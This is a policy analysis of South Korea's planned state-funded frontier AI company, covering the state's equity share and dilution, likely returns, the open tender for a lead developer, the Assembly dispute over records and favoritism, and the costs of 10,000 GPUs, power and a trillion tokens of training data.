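Ryu said the state's roughly 5 trillion won needed a "corresponding" private investment. The Korean word suggests a comparable sum without fixing a ratio. At the 23 October hearing, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha instead put the total at 16 trillion won, with 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from private investors, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*. In his reported replies, Bae neither confirmed nor corrected the figure.

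If all investors pay the same price per share, the state's stake is its contribution divided by the total invested. The table uses the more exact figure of 4.7 trillion won for the state's contribution.

| | Equal match | Park Jeong-ha's figure |
|---|---|---|
| State investment (trillion won) | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Private investment (trillion won) | 4.7 | 11.0 |
| Total (trillion won) | 9.4 | 15.7 |
| State's share | 50% | 30% |
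| Public money for each private won | 1.00 won | 0.43 won |

The state would own less if the lead developer also received shares for its existing model and team. If the partners valued the model and team at 3 trillion won, the state would own 38% under the equal match and 25% under the larger one. The private match could also bring in less new money if companies may count staff time or chips they already own.

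Korean law offers a possible explanation for the 11 trillion won. Under the Act on the Management of Public Institutions, the government can designate a company as a public institution if the state owns at least half of it, or owns at least 30% and effectively controls it. Designation can bring government supervision of management and pay, which would make it harder to compete for AI researchers. For 4.7 trillion won to buy 30% of a company, the total has to be

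4.7 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 15.7 trillion won

and the private part is then 11 trillion. The figure may therefore come from a plan to keep the state's share at or just below 30%, although no official has said so.

The ministry has already had trouble with a large public stake. In 2025 it invited companies to join the state in an SPC for the National AI Computing Center. The original terms gave public investors 51% and let them require the private partners to buy back the public shares. Two tenders attracted no bids. In September 2025 the ministry reduced the public share to below 30% and dropped the buyback, and a consortium led by Samsung SDS applied the following month. The ministry also dropped a requirement to use Korean AI chips, so the smaller stake may not have been decisive. Still, companies are likely to be wary of an equal match that gives the state half of the frontier company.

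A smaller stake gives the state less control. Under Korea's Commercial Act, shareholders normally elect directors by a majority of the votes cast, but need two thirds to amend the company's charter or sell its whole business. The state could block any of these decisions with half the shares, but not with 30% if all the other shareholders voted together.

The state can negotiate specific protections without a large stake. A shareholders' agreement could require the state's consent before the company sells the model or moves it abroad. That would serve the strategic purpose better than a general power to outvote the company's managers, who will know more than the state about training models.

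### When the company needs more money

A frontier model needs regular successors, so the company will probably have to raise more capital within a few years. Suppose new investors put in 10 trillion won when the company is worth 20 trillion. Investors call this its pre-money valuation, because it excludes the new money. Afterwards the company is worth 30 trillion won, and each existing share of ownership shrinks:

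new share = old share × 20 ÷ (20 + 10)

If a company valued at 20 trillion won raises 10 trillion won by selling new shares to other investors, a 30% state stake falls to 20%, and a 50% stake falls to one third. The state's shares keep their value, since 30% of 20 trillion and 20% of 30 trillion are both 6 trillion won, but the state loses influence. If it started with half the shares, the other shareholders would now hold exactly the two thirds they need to sell the business.

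A fall in the company's value is more serious. If the company were worth only 5 trillion won before investors put in the same 10 trillion, the state's 30% stake would shrink to 10%, worth 1.5 trillion won.

To keep a 30% stake, the state would have to supply 30% of the new money, or 3 trillion won. That is only about 1.5% of the Future Response Fund, which 임 puts at 201.5 trillion won. But the government should probably plan for its share to fall, because the extra tax revenue behind the fund may end in 2029 and each new funding round would revive the argument about giving so much public money to one company.

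### Whether the public can share in the returns

The ministry presents equity as a way to share returns with the public, but it has not published a revenue forecast or a plan for distributing profits. If all shares carry equal rights and pay no dividends, the state recovers its investment only if the company is worth at least the total invested, which is 9.4 trillion won under the equal match and 15.7 trillion won under the larger match.

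Most of the state's money will buy something that loses value quickly. In offering chips to the contest's teams, the ministry treated one of Nvidia's B200s as equal to two of the older H100s. Nvidia launched those generations about two years apart. If the value of the Vera Rubin chips also halves every two years, 3.85 trillion won of chips will be worth this much after four years:

3.85 × 0.5² ≈ 0.96 trillion won

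Shortages can keep older chips expensive for a while, so this is only a rough guide. But if the company owned nothing else of value by then, a state with half the shares would have lost about 90% of its investment.

The company therefore has to make its profits by selling the model's services. On the same assumption, the chips lose about 720 billion won in value a year. At 20,000 won a month, the company would need three million paying subscribers to cover that loss, or about one in eight of the 23 million people in Korea who use generative AI. Salaries, electricity and data would cost extra. The company would also compete with stronger American services, Chinese models that anyone can download and the government's own free chatbot.

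Business customers are a better prospect. Banks, defense suppliers and public bodies may pay extra for a capable Korean model that keeps their data in the country, but many of them could use a smaller, cheaper model for routine work. Publishing the model's weights would also reduce the company's revenue, because other companies could sell access to the model without paying for its development.

The state could still make a profit before the company does, since investors value young technology companies on expected growth. To collect that profit, it would have to sell its shares on the stock market, to the partners or to another investor. A foreign technology company might offer the highest price, but selling control to it would defeat the purpose of a national strategic asset. If the state never sells, it would earn only dividends, which would leave the company less money for the next generation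 of chips. The most workable compromise would be to sell most of the shares and keep a contractual veto over any transfer of the model, although buyers would pay somewhat less.

Even a good result would be modest for each citizen. In the earlier example, where the company was worth 20 trillion won and the state owned half, the state gained 5.3 trillion won, or a one-time gain of about 100,000 won per resident. Equity may recover some of the cost and can limit a windfall to private owners, but the expected profit is not a good reason to start the project. The main public benefit would have to come from better security and people using the model. The state could secure part of that benefit without selling shares, for example by requiring cheap access for hospitals, schools and researchers, though this would somewhat reduce the value of its stake.

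### The state as first customer

Some people in industry and universities want the government to buy Korean AI as well as fund its development. 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*, gathered their reactions the day after the budget vote. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer science professor at Keimyung University, said the government should be the first customer of Korean AI companies, buying commercial services and building as few public chatbots of its own as possible. Startups could then show other customers a record of successful deliveries.

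Kim Dong-hwan, head of the AI company 42Maru, also called on the government to create early demand. Kim would judge the AI budget by how many companies grow because of AI and how much economic value they produce, rather than by how much the government spends.

Current public demand could not support the frontier company. AI for Everyone, the free public chatbot, has a proposed 2027 budget of 250 billion won, according to 서. Renting about 2,000 B200 chips takes about 160 billion won of that, leaving 90 billion for everything else. Even if all of that went to the frontier company, it would cover only an eighth of the annual depreciation of the company's chips.

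Public purchases would still be a useful test of a model, because an agency that pays from its own budget has some reason to check whether the model works. The test is worth little if the agency cannot refuse to buy. A government that owns half of a supplier may prefer it to a better rival, and the private shareholders would collect half of the excess profit on an overpriced contract. Agencies should therefore let the finalists in the foundation model contest and other developers compete for the same contracts.

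An advance purchase commitment would help more. The government would promise to buy a fixed amount of service if a model passed a published test by a set date. Private investors and KDB could include that revenue in their calculations, and the government would owe nothing under the commitment if the model failed.

### Whether companies will invest willingly

Park Jeong-ha objected at the October hearing that a company with 16 trillion won in capital could give particular interests a monopoly, and that collecting 11 trillion won could put pressure on businesses. According to 서 and ZDNet Korea, Bae responded to the concern about favoritism but not to the one about pressure on businesses.

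Korean politicians have reason to take that risk seriously. In 2017 the Constitutional Court removed President Park Geun-hye from office, partly over two foundations that had collected 77.4 billion won from large business groups. The court found that she had infringed the companies' property rights and their freedom to manage their own affairs. Unlike those donors, investors in the frontier project would receive shares. But a company that depends on government licenses and contracts may find it hard to refuse to invest, even if the shares are overpriced.

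The sums are also large for the likely participants. Eleven trillion won is about six times SK Telecom's 2024 operating profit. Startups could contribute only by bringing in outside investors, so a large match would favor big business groups even if the ministry opened the tender to everyone.

If an investor with no other business before the ministry, such as a pension fund or private investment firm, put in a substantial sum at the same price and on the same terms as the state, that would be good evidence that the price was fair. The ministry could also publish the terms before it approaches companies and promise that declining to invest will not affect their other government support.

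유 made nearly the opposite complaint in mid-October, writing that companies still could not tell what they would gain from taking part. The chips are the clearest attraction, since few Korean companies could buy 10,000 Vera Rubin chips on their own. Under an equal match, each private won brings one won of public money. If the private share is 11 trillion won, each private won brings only 0.43 won of public money, and a company might prefer to spend its own money on a smaller model that it owns completely.

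A telephone company investing in the SPC may care less about dividends than about using the model in its own products, while a financial investor wants the SPC to charge that company full price. Neither can work out what a share is worth until the ministry decides who may use the model and on what terms.

### Other state investments

The National Growth Fund, a Korean state-backed fund for advanced industries, is the closest recent comparison. *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인* (도, 2026) reports that on 26 November 2026 the fund approved financing for HMG AI Factory, a special-purpose company that Hyundai Motor Group set up. HMG AI Factory will buy about 20,000 GPUs and lease them to Hyundai, Kia and other group companies for work on self-driving cars and robots.

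The SPC's shareholders are contributing 440.8 billion won, of which 216 billion comes from a state fund and the rest from Hyundai companies. The SPC is also borrowing 1.76 trillion won, including 1 trillion from the same state fund. The state therefore owns 49% of the SPC but supplies 55% of its financing, mostly through loans, which are repaid before shareholders are paid.

In the United States, the government agreed in August 2025 to buy 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It used money it had already awarded to Intel, mostly as grants, but not yet paid. The Korean ministry similarly replaced a planned grant with equity. Intel announced that the government would take no board seat and would vote with the company's board, with limited exceptions. The government paid $20.47 a share. By the end of 2025 the shares traded at about $37, which made the full stake worth about $16 billion.

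| | Frontier project | HMG AI Factory | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| State equity | 4.7 trillion won | 216 billion won | $8.9 billion |
| State's share | Undecided, perhaps 30–50% | 49% | 9.9% |
| Other new financing | Private match of 4.7 trillion or 11 trillion won | 225 billion won of equity and 1.76 trillion won of loans | None in the same deal |
| Main source of revenue | No committed customers | Hyundai group companies | Existing chip customers |
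| Result so far | No developer chosen | Financing approved in November 2026 | Paper gain of about 80% by the end of 2025 |

The US government's stake in Intel shows that a state can make a large paper profit on a strategic investment. But Intel was an established company with about $53 billion in annual revenue, and the government bought its shares below the market price. The government can also check the market value of its stake on any trading day, which South Korea won't be able to do with the frontier company unless it lists on a stock exchange.

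HMG AI Factory has no results yet, but its structure would suit part of the frontier project. Loans can supply four fifths of its financing because group companies are due to pay rent for the chips. The ministry could put its GPUs in a separate SPC, finance them partly with loans and lease them to the lead developer. If the developer failed, the SPC could lease the chips to someone else. Lenders would require the developer to commit to several years of rent, which a startup probably could not do without a guarantee from a larger partner or the state.

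## Choosing the lead developer by open tender

The ministry will choose the lead developer through a *gongmo*, a public call for proposals. Reviewers score the applicants' plans, so the lowest bid does not automatically win.

### The timetable

At the 2 October briefing, Vice Minister Ryu said it would be difficult to issue the call before the Assembly approved the money, but that the ministry was preparing to issue it immediately afterward. The ministry would then choose a developer in February at the earliest, 이 reported. The Korea Development Bank also has to complete its financial review in this period.

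The Assembly approved the budget on 2 December. As of 6 December, the ministry does not appear to have issued the call or published draft criteria. Writing about the approved budget on 3 December, 김 described the plan for a top-tier model but did not mention a call.

The four-day delay was minor, but the ministry seems to have missed an earlier date. Nam reported after the briefing that the ministry would publish an outline of the application criteria in October. On 23 October, Bae told the Assembly that the ministry was still working out how the project would operate, and in mid-November officials and companies were still discussing what to support. The October date was already doubtful at the briefing, where Choi Dong-won, the ministry's director for AI infrastructure, said that budget procedure did not allow the ministry to announce the details before the vote.

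If the call comes out on 15 December and gives applicants 30 days, about as long as they had in the 2025 foundation model contest, applications will close on 14 January. That would leave about six weeks until the end of February for both the evaluation and the bank's review. In 2025 the ministry took only two weeks after the deadline to choose its five teams, but it was giving them chips and data and had no shares to price.

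The contest makes the schedule tighter still. Ryu said the ministry would take the contest's results into account when it chose the frontier developer, and the third-stage results are due in mid-February. If the ministry waits for them, it will have about two weeks left in February to finish scoring the bids, so a decision in March or later seems more likely.

A short application period would also favor large business groups, which can assemble lawyers, partners and money within weeks. A start-up would have to find investors for a project whose terms nobody has seen yet.

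### Who may apply

The tender is open to single companies, consortia and SPCs, according to the ministry's announcement, as reported by Reuters and relayed by 凤凰网. Members of a consortium bid together but remain separate companies. To bid as an SPC, the members would have to found a new company and divide its shares before knowing how large a stake the state wanted. The ministry has not decided whether to invest through an SPC, so most groups will probably bid as consortia and offer to found a company if they win.

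The ministry hopes that start-ups, large companies, universities and researchers will all play leading roles. Ryu said that start-ups with strong technology must have a fair chance to take part. Neither statement explains how this would work when the project has one lead developer.

The contest offers a partial model. SK Telecom's original consortium included the games company Krafton, the chip start-up Rebellions, Seoul National University and the science university KAIST. Each could contribute what it was good at without paying for the whole effort. Partners in an equity project also have to agree on what each contribution is worth. For example, a university that lends ten researchers for three years will want to know whether it gets shares, a fee or only the right to publish the results.

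Small companies have reason to worry about being left out. Park Ji-hwan, who heads the AI company ThinkforBL, told 김 that the government could not help everyone but should correct any gaps caused by uneven funding. Ko Byoung-chul, the Keimyung University professor who wants the state to buy Korean AI, called on the government to publish its GPU allocation rules early and reserve some GPUs for smaller companies and university laboratories. Ko was talking about the government's GPUs in general, but the frontier tender could include a similar condition.

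### How the scoring could decide the winner

The right to apply is worth little to a start-up if the scoring favors money. Suppose reviewers give each bid one score for technology and another for financial strength. A start-up receives 90 for technology and 50 for finance, while a telephone company receives 70 and 90. If technology has a weight of w and finance has the rest, the two bids tie when

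90w + 50(1 − w) = 70w + 90(1 − w)

This gives w = 2/3, so the start-up wins only if technology counts for more than two thirds of the total.

The ministry could instead make finance a pass-or-fail requirement. Any bidder with firm commitments for the matching private funding would qualify, and the ministry would choose among the qualifying bidders on technology. This would help a start-up only if it had a rich partner.

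The call for bids should also tell bidders what goal the model must meet. Ryu said the ministry was discussing a specific goal with experts to replace what he called the vague standard of 95% of a frontier model. A model six months behind the best Chinese one would cost much less than a model one month behind, so without a common goal, reviewers would be comparing prices for different products.

If several groups bid, the ministry could also ask each one what share of the company it would give the state for its 4.7 trillion won. In a company with assets of 9.4 trillion won, a ten-percentage-point difference in ownership is worth 940 billion won. The ministry will get a better offer while the groups are still competing than after it has named a winner.

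### An advantage for the finalists

Ryu cited the two contest finalists' reasonable expectations and their trust in government policy as reasons to consider giving them an incentive, 안 reports. He weighed these against fairness to outside companies and the risk of distorting the allocation of resources. Choi added that the ministry did not want to choose a company merely because it had taken part in the contest.

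The argument from trust is weak, because nobody promised the teams an advantage in a project that did not exist when they applied. The ministry will have kept its word if it provides the chips it promised the finalists for 2027.

A better argument is that the contest has produced evidence of ability. A team that has trained a large model from scratch and let outside experts read the logs has shown that it can do the work, which a newcomer can only claim. But this applies to every team with such a record, including Motif, which had the highest score on the Artificial Analysis index when the ministry eliminated it in August. The ministry could ask all bidders for training logs and independent test results, and give credit for those instead of for being a finalist.

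A small bonus could decide the tender. In August, Motif's total was about four points below the average of the other three teams, so a bonus of five points out of 100 would have put it above that average.

Another problem is that companies may have to submit their bids before they know who the finalists are. Only one of LG, SK Telecom and Upstage will drop out, so if they are equally likely to survive, each has a two-in-three chance of receiving the bonus. A consortium that includes any two of them is certain to contain a finalist. If a consortium needed only one finalist to earn the bonus, outside companies would have a reason to recruit two contest teams even if they didn't need both. Limiting the bonus to finalist-led bids would remove this incentive but make it harder for a stronger outside company to lead.

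The third-stage scores raise a similar problem even without a formal bonus. In October the ministry was still working out the criteria for that stage with the three remaining teams. If the scores count in the frontier tender, those teams will have helped design part of the test they take against outside bidders. The ministry should either let every bidder submit a model to the same tests or leave the scores out of the tender.

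### Who might bid

As of 6 December, no company appears to have said publicly whether it will bid or which partners it would accept. The contest companies told the ministry that competing at the frontier would require an effort like this one, but they might benefit from the project and gave this advice before they knew what they would have to pay.

The need for private matching funds will probably largely determine who bids. An equal match would require 4.7 trillion won, more than the combined operating profit of SK Telecom and Naver in 2024, which was about 3.8 trillion won. Most developers will therefore need a much richer partner, and the memory chipmakers are the obvious candidates. SK Hynix, which belongs to the same group as SK Telecom, made an operating profit of about 23.5 trillion won in 2024. LG has no memory business, and Upstage would have to raise nearly all the money from outside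 the company.

Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao, which declined to re-enter the contest in January, might be more willing to enter this tender because the prize is far larger and the winner would not face another elimination round every six months. Losing could still damage a company's reputation. The ministry could reduce that risk by promising not to publish unsuccessful bidders' scores, but it would then have to explain its choice in some other way, since critics have already attacked it for withholding scores in the contest.

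If the leading developers follow their own advice and pool their resources, the ministry may receive only one serious bid. This happened with the National AI Computing Center, where a single consortium came forward after two tenders had failed. One strong consortium might build the best model, but the ministry could no longer rely on competition to get a fair price. It would need to set a minimum technical score and a maximum share price before opening the bid, and be prepared to reject the bid if it failed either test.

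### The dispute in the National Assembly

Park Jeong-ha of the People Power Party challenged the project at two hearings in October. On the morning of 6 October he said that the government had achieved little compared with its publicity, and that some people even suspected an "AI Daejang-dong". Bae replied that the project had not appeared suddenly and that the government had discussed it in various ways, 서 and 안 reported.

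In Daejang-dong, a district of Seongnam, a city near Seoul, a public developer and private investors carried out a housing project through a jointly owned company. The public developer held just over half of the shares but had agreed to a limited return. Private investors with about 7% of the shares received roughly 400 billion won in dividends, more than twice as much as the public developer. President Lee was mayor of Seongnam when the project began, and prosecutors charged him over it in 2023. He has denied wrongdoing, and the court suspended the trial after he became president in 2025.

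Park went further in a statement on 23 October, reported in *박정하 "李정부 프론티어 AI 사업, 3쪽 자료로 예산 4조…AI 대장동 의문"* (송, 2026). He accused the government of basing a 4 trillion won budget on three pages of material, and wondered whether the real purpose was to create jobs for the administration's allies and another "reservoir", a Korean political term for a hidden pool of money. Edaily reported that Bae reacted angrily to the Daejang-dong comparison at that day's hearing.

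The reported exchanges contain no evidence that anyone has arranged to profit from the frontier project. The ministry has not chosen a developer, and there is no company or contract yet through which anyone could receive the money. The comparison with Daejang-dong is more useful as a warning about how the state writes its contract. There, the public sector's majority stake did not entitle it to most of the profit, because a separate agreement determined who received it. The ministry would therefore need to publish the frontier project's rules for dividing profits as well as the size of the state's stake.

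#### Missing records

Park's complaint about records has the most support, because Bae partly conceded it. On 6 October Park asked whether Bae and a few colleagues had settled the matter inside the ministry. Bae said the proposal was his own and acknowledged that some minutes were unfinished. When Park pressed him for the meeting papers, Bae said releasing them would require consulting other ministries and the presidential office, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*.

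Bae gave a more definite answer at the second hearing, saying that officials had kept minutes of some discussions but not others, and that the ministry had handed over everything it had officially recorded, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. Part of the decision therefore has no written record. This makes it harder for Bae to prove that nobody acted improperly, though it does not show that anyone did.

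Bae also helped Park's case when he said on 6 October that the project was still at the idea stage, five weeks after the cabinet had approved the budget proposal. The ministry can reasonably reserve money before it settles every detail, but lawmakers had to judge whether 4.7 trillion won was the right amount without knowing who would receive it or on what terms.

#### The three pages

Park's claim about the three pages is harder to assess, because they may have been the whole basis for the budget or only a summary the ministry prepared for lawmakers. The price of the racks probably accounts for most of the budget, but it does not explain why Korea needs 10,000 chips rather than 5,000 or 20,000. The closest to a public explanation is Bae's estimate in July that a Mythos-class model would take about 10,000.

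The draft budget of 29 May could help settle the matter. Ministries must submit their budget requests by the end of May every year, so the date is unremarkable. According to ZDNet Korea, Bae said the ministry had prepared the project for that deadline after Mythos appeared in April, which gave it less than two months. A first proposal prepared that quickly could plausibly have been thin, but officials had another three months to improve it before the cabinet's decision.

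Bae would not hand over the draft because the budget authorities objected that no ministry had ever given one to the Assembly. They may fear that releasing one draft would lead to demands for all the others and make ministries negotiate less openly. Allowing lawmakers to read the document without taking a copy is a reasonable compromise, but the public still cannot check Park's claim. No lawmaker appears to have reported what the draft contains.

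#### Who decided

Park also asked whether President Lee had ordered the project. Bae said Lee had not, and that he had not heard the president's reaction directly. Bae had explained the project at a fiscal strategy meeting and at the ministry's policy briefing, both of which Lee attended, according to ZDNet Korea.

Bae's denial that the president ordered the project is consistent with his earlier statement that he had discussed the proposal with the presidential office, since a president can allow a minister's project to go ahead without ordering it. No published document contradicts Bae. But his denial doesn't address how much the president's staff influenced the plan, which the missing minutes might have shown. Lee has since promoted the project in his budget speech, so he now shares political responsibility for it, whoever had the idea.

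#### Favoritism

Park's other main charge was that a company with so much capital could become a monopoly that benefited particular interests. Bae answered that the ministry had consulted the budget authorities and then replaced its original plan for the two finalists with a separate tender and equity to prevent this.

In early September the ministry had not decided how to connect the frontier work to the contest, which fits this account. The May draft would be a stronger test. If it proposed a grant to the two finalists, that would support Bae's explanation of what changed, although it would not prove why it changed.

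The new plan is fairer in that more companies can compete, although it is riskier because a single lead developer may control resources that two finalists would have shared under the old plan. Equity affects only what the state receives in return, not how fairly it chooses the developer. The ministry has not settled the criteria, the reviewers or whether the finalists will have any advantage, and whether it avoids favoritism will depend mainly on these.

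Bae's career makes the choice of reviewers especially important. He headed LG AI Research until the government nominated him as minister in June 2025, and LG is one of the three teams still in the contest. There is no evidence that he has favored LG, but Korea's conflict-of-interest law generally requires officials to report ties to any organization they worked for in the two years before taking office, and to step aside from decisions about public funding for it. If LG bids, alone or in a consortium, Bae should leave the selection to others, and the ministry should publish the reviewers' names and any ties to the bidders once it has announced the result.

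## Concentrating chips, data and talent in one effort

The foundation model contest divides its chips among several teams, while the frontier project will give one lead developer about ten times as many chips as each of those teams gets. Industry representatives asked for a similar approach in February 2025, before the contest began, telling the Democratic Party that the government should supply large quantities of GPUs to a few companies, according to Asiae's *Democrats Focus Intensely on 'AI Support Measures' at Supplementary Budget Meeting*. The ministry chose five teams for the contest that August. By 2 July 2026, when Korean media reported a plan for 5 trillion won and 10,000 GPUs, officials had come to favor what Kim and Han (2026), in *Government*, called "selection and concentration". The ministry said that day that nothing was final.

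### The argument for pooling

The case for one effort rests on three claims: that a model's ability depends on the largest single training effort behind it, that each team's share of resources in the contest is too small to build a frontier model, and that one Korean team can make good use of all the chips, data and talent.

The claim about the largest effort is mostly right, because developers cannot add separately trained models together. Three teams with 3,000 chips each will produce three middling models. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, which allows a rough estimate of what division costs. If N equally skilled teams share the chips, each trails a single pooled team by

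delay in years ≈ log N ÷ log 4.5

The delay is about five and a half months for two teams and nearly nine months for three, which is slightly longer than Motif 3's lag behind the American leader in August. The formula assumes that the teams are equally skilled, a large assumption in Korea, where Motif outscored LG and SK Telecom on the Artificial Analysis index.

Ryu's statement that 1,000 chips per team are too few is convincing, but it doesn't show how many would be enough. Two teams sharing the new purchase would each have 5,000 newer-generation chips. The only public estimate of how many are needed appears to be Bae's, at about 10,000.

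The claim that one team can use all the chips is the least tested of the three. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on 1,536 chips. Larger clusters break down more often because one faulty part can stop the whole run. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 1,536 chips would stop about every 33 hours and a run on 10,000 about every five. The team needs software that saves progress, finds the fault and restarts the run quickly. Korean engineers can learn to handle these failures, but they will be learning on very expensive machines.

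According to 안, Ryu said outside experts broadly agreed with the contest companies on pooling. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University suggested to Lee that pooling could be more effective than continuing the contest.

### What rivalry offers

Motif is the best argument against choosing one team early. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) reports that the company had fewer than 30 people, had raised $17 million, and had spent about $15 million on computing for Motif 3, including experiments. Motif entered the contest only because a place opened up. If officials had picked a single team at the start, they would almost certainly have picked a different one.

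Several teams also provide a fallback. Suppose one pooled team has a 50% chance of reaching the target, while each of two half-sized teams has a chance q. If their results are independent, at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)²

This reaches 50% when q is about 29%, so splitting the money is better if each smaller team keeps at least that chance. In practice the threshold is higher, because late chips or poor data would hurt both teams at once.

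Rivalry also puts pressure on the developers. Ryu said in October that the ministry had used intense competition to overcome its shortage of resources (Nam). A sole developer would still compete with American and Chinese models, but no Korean rival could take over its chips if it performed badly. Bae told the Assembly on 23 October that failure could seriously affect the economy and industry, and that the government had to make the project succeed (서). After that statement, the minister will find it hard to stop the project if it is weak.

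Rival teams are most useful early, when nobody knows which design is best and small experiments can compare them, while pooling is most useful for the final training run. The ministry could set aside 1,000 of the 10,000 chips for three months, only 2.5% of the first year's chip time, so that two or three groups within the project could test different designs.

### What the chip money buys

The state has already bought GPUs in two rounds. The first, in 2025, put 13,000 chips in data centers run by Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, according to the OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026). 최's *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급* (2026) reports that for the second, the ministry chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group to install 2,016 Vera Rubin chips and 7,688 of Nvidia's older B300s. The table also includes HMG AI Factory, Hyundai's chip-leasing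 company. Its price per chip is its total financing divided by its planned number of chips.

| Purchase | GPUs | Cost (trillion won) | Cost per GPU (million won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, 2025 | 13,000 | 1.46 | 112 |
| Government, 2026 | 9,704 | 2.08 | 214 |
| HMG AI Factory | about 20,000 | 2.2 | 110 |
| Frontier project, 2027 | 10,000 | 3.85 | 385 |

The frontier project's price of about $286,000 per GPU almost certainly covers more than the chip. A standard Vera Rubin rack also contains 36 ordinary processors, memory and the links between its 72 GPUs. In the government's follow-up AI plan of April 2025, the GPU budget paid for servers and a common operating environment. The ministry attributed the higher cost of the 2026 round partly to memory and storage prices, so that round's budget evidently covered memory and storage too.

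The 2026 purchase provides a rough check on the figure of 385 million won per chip. If its Vera Rubin chips also cost that much, the B300s cost about 170 million won each, 50% more than the average chip in 2025. That is plausible for a newer chip in a year of rising memory prices, so the 385 million won probably includes servers, storage and networking. It probably excludes the building, because in the earlier rounds the cloud companies installed the equipment in their own data centers.

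The number of chips may still change. In the 2026 round, the ministry inspected the bidders' sites and then negotiated quantities within a fixed budget, according to *2조원 규모 정부 GPU 사업 우선협상대상자에 삼성SDS·네이버클라우드·엘리스그룹* (최, 2026). If it negotiates within a fixed budget again and the price per chip rises by 10%, it will get about 9,100 chips.

#### Delivery

박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, reported on 2 December that Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month. Korea needs about 140, or roughly four days of that output, so its place in the queue matters more than Nvidia's capacity.

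Contracts and construction take longer. Asiae's 2025 column *Development of 'Korean-Style ChatGPT' Faces Hurdles from the Start* warned that state GPU contracts take several months. The ministry named the winners of its 2026 round on 8 June, and Naver Cloud was still building its Vera Rubin installation in late November. On a similar schedule, a developer chosen in March 2027 would not have its new cluster before the autumn. Nvidia plans to sell containers holding seven racks each, which it says could cut installation from about six months to as little as 14 days at a prepared site. Twenty containers would hold the whole purchase, but the electricity and cooling would have to be ready.

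While it waits, the government intends to start with 7,000 GPUs it already has, then use 8,000 leased for industry, universities and research institutes, according to *과기정통부, 내년 AI 예산 85% 증액…9.4조 투입해 모델·산업·국민 AI 키운다* (장, 2026). These should allow the developer to prepare data and run experiments from March. If they are spread across several data centers, they are a poor substitute for one large cluster, because links between sites are much slower than links within a site.

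#### Site, power and ownership

The same problem could affect the new chips. In 2026 the ministry split its Vera Rubin purchase between two companies, with 1,008 chips each. If it spread 10,000 chips across several hosts in 2027, the project would have one developer and one budget but no single machine for the largest training run. The tender should therefore require all the chips to be at one site, or at least enough of them at one site for that run.

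As of 6 December, the ministry does not appear to have named a location. An ordinary server rack draws less than 10 kilowatts and a Vera Rubin rack more than 200, which is too much heat for air cooling alone, 강 (2026), in *GPU 1008장 45평에”…네이버클라우드, '베라 루빈'에 맞춰 서버실 다시 짠다*, reported. Naver Cloud is redesigning its server rooms to carry liquid directly to the chips. Its 1,008 GPUs fit into about 150 square meters, so space is a minor concern. At 200 kilowatts each, 140 racks need

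140 × 200 kW = 28 MW

Cooling and other equipment might bring the total to 35 megawatts. At about 180 won per kilowatt-hour, close to Korea's recent industrial price, electricity to run the cluster all year would cost around 55 billion won. The three frontier budget lines do not list this cost separately.

Korea can supply that much electricity. Naver alone plans to build a gigawatt of data centers, according to Kan and colleagues. Finding 35 megawatts in a liquid-cooled building by mid-2027 is harder. The National AI Computing Center, which the government once expected to open by 2027, had broken ground by September 2026 and is unlikely to be ready for the start. An existing Naver Cloud or Samsung SDS site would be quicker, but either company might also join a bid. The ministry would then have to make the site available to every bidder on the same terms.

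Ownership of the chips is undecided. State ownership would preserve some of the fallback that competing developers provide, because the state could give the chips to another team if the developer failed. If the developer owned them, the state might first have to negotiate with other shareholders or creditors.

The cluster will be large by the standards of Korea's earlier programs, but not by current international standards. Japan's first national AI factory, for example, will have 27,500 Rubin GPUs in 382 racks, according to TechSpot's *Japan's first national AI factory will use 27,500 GPUs* (2026).

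### A trillion tokens at 0.8 won each

The ministry will pay 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens, or around $590 per million tokens. Ordinary pretraining text is far cheaper. Upstage used its 2.8 billion won from the contest's first stage to assemble a trillion tokens of pretraining text and 500,000 items for post-training. The ministry's 800 billion won is 286 times as much for about the same number of tokens.

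In August 2026 the ministry released 29 of the teams' datasets, totaling 1.56 trillion tokens, for anyone to download (최, 2026, *과기정통부, '독파모' 학습 데이터 29종 개방⋯1.56조 토큰 규모*). The new purchase makes sense only if it buys data much better than what is already public.

At this price, a full training corpus of 20 trillion tokens, the size of Upstage's, would cost 16 trillion won, more than three times the state's whole investment. The developer will therefore have to get most of its text from the web, open collections and other models.

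Books are one possible source of data. At the ministry's average price, a book of 100,000 tokens would earn its publisher about 80,000 won. Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors came to about $3,000 a book, or 4 million won, as Jason Lee (2026) notes in a Prism Agenda blog post on data prices. That sum was compensation for pirated copies, so it is a poor guide to license prices, but publishers will know about it when they negotiate. Korean books could not supply a trillion tokens anyway, because that would take ten million books of this length and Korean publishers release roughly 65,000 new titles a year.

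Expert work costs far more. Mercor, a company that hires specialists to train AI, quotes rates of $75 to more than $200 an hour, Lee reports. An expert might write a hard problem, solve it and check the answer, producing perhaps 1,000 tokens in an hour. At $100 an hour, that is $100,000 per million tokens, about 170 times the ministry's average. The material can still be worth buying because reinforcement learning can reuse the same problem thousands of times.

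The average price therefore probably covers a mix of expensive and cheap data. If half the budget paid for expert work at these rates, it would buy about three million hours, equal to 1,500 people working full time for a year. They would produce only three billion tokens, or 0.3% of the total. The other half could buy the remaining 997 billion tokens at about 0.4 won each, enough for some licensed archives and a lot of cleaned or machine-generated text.

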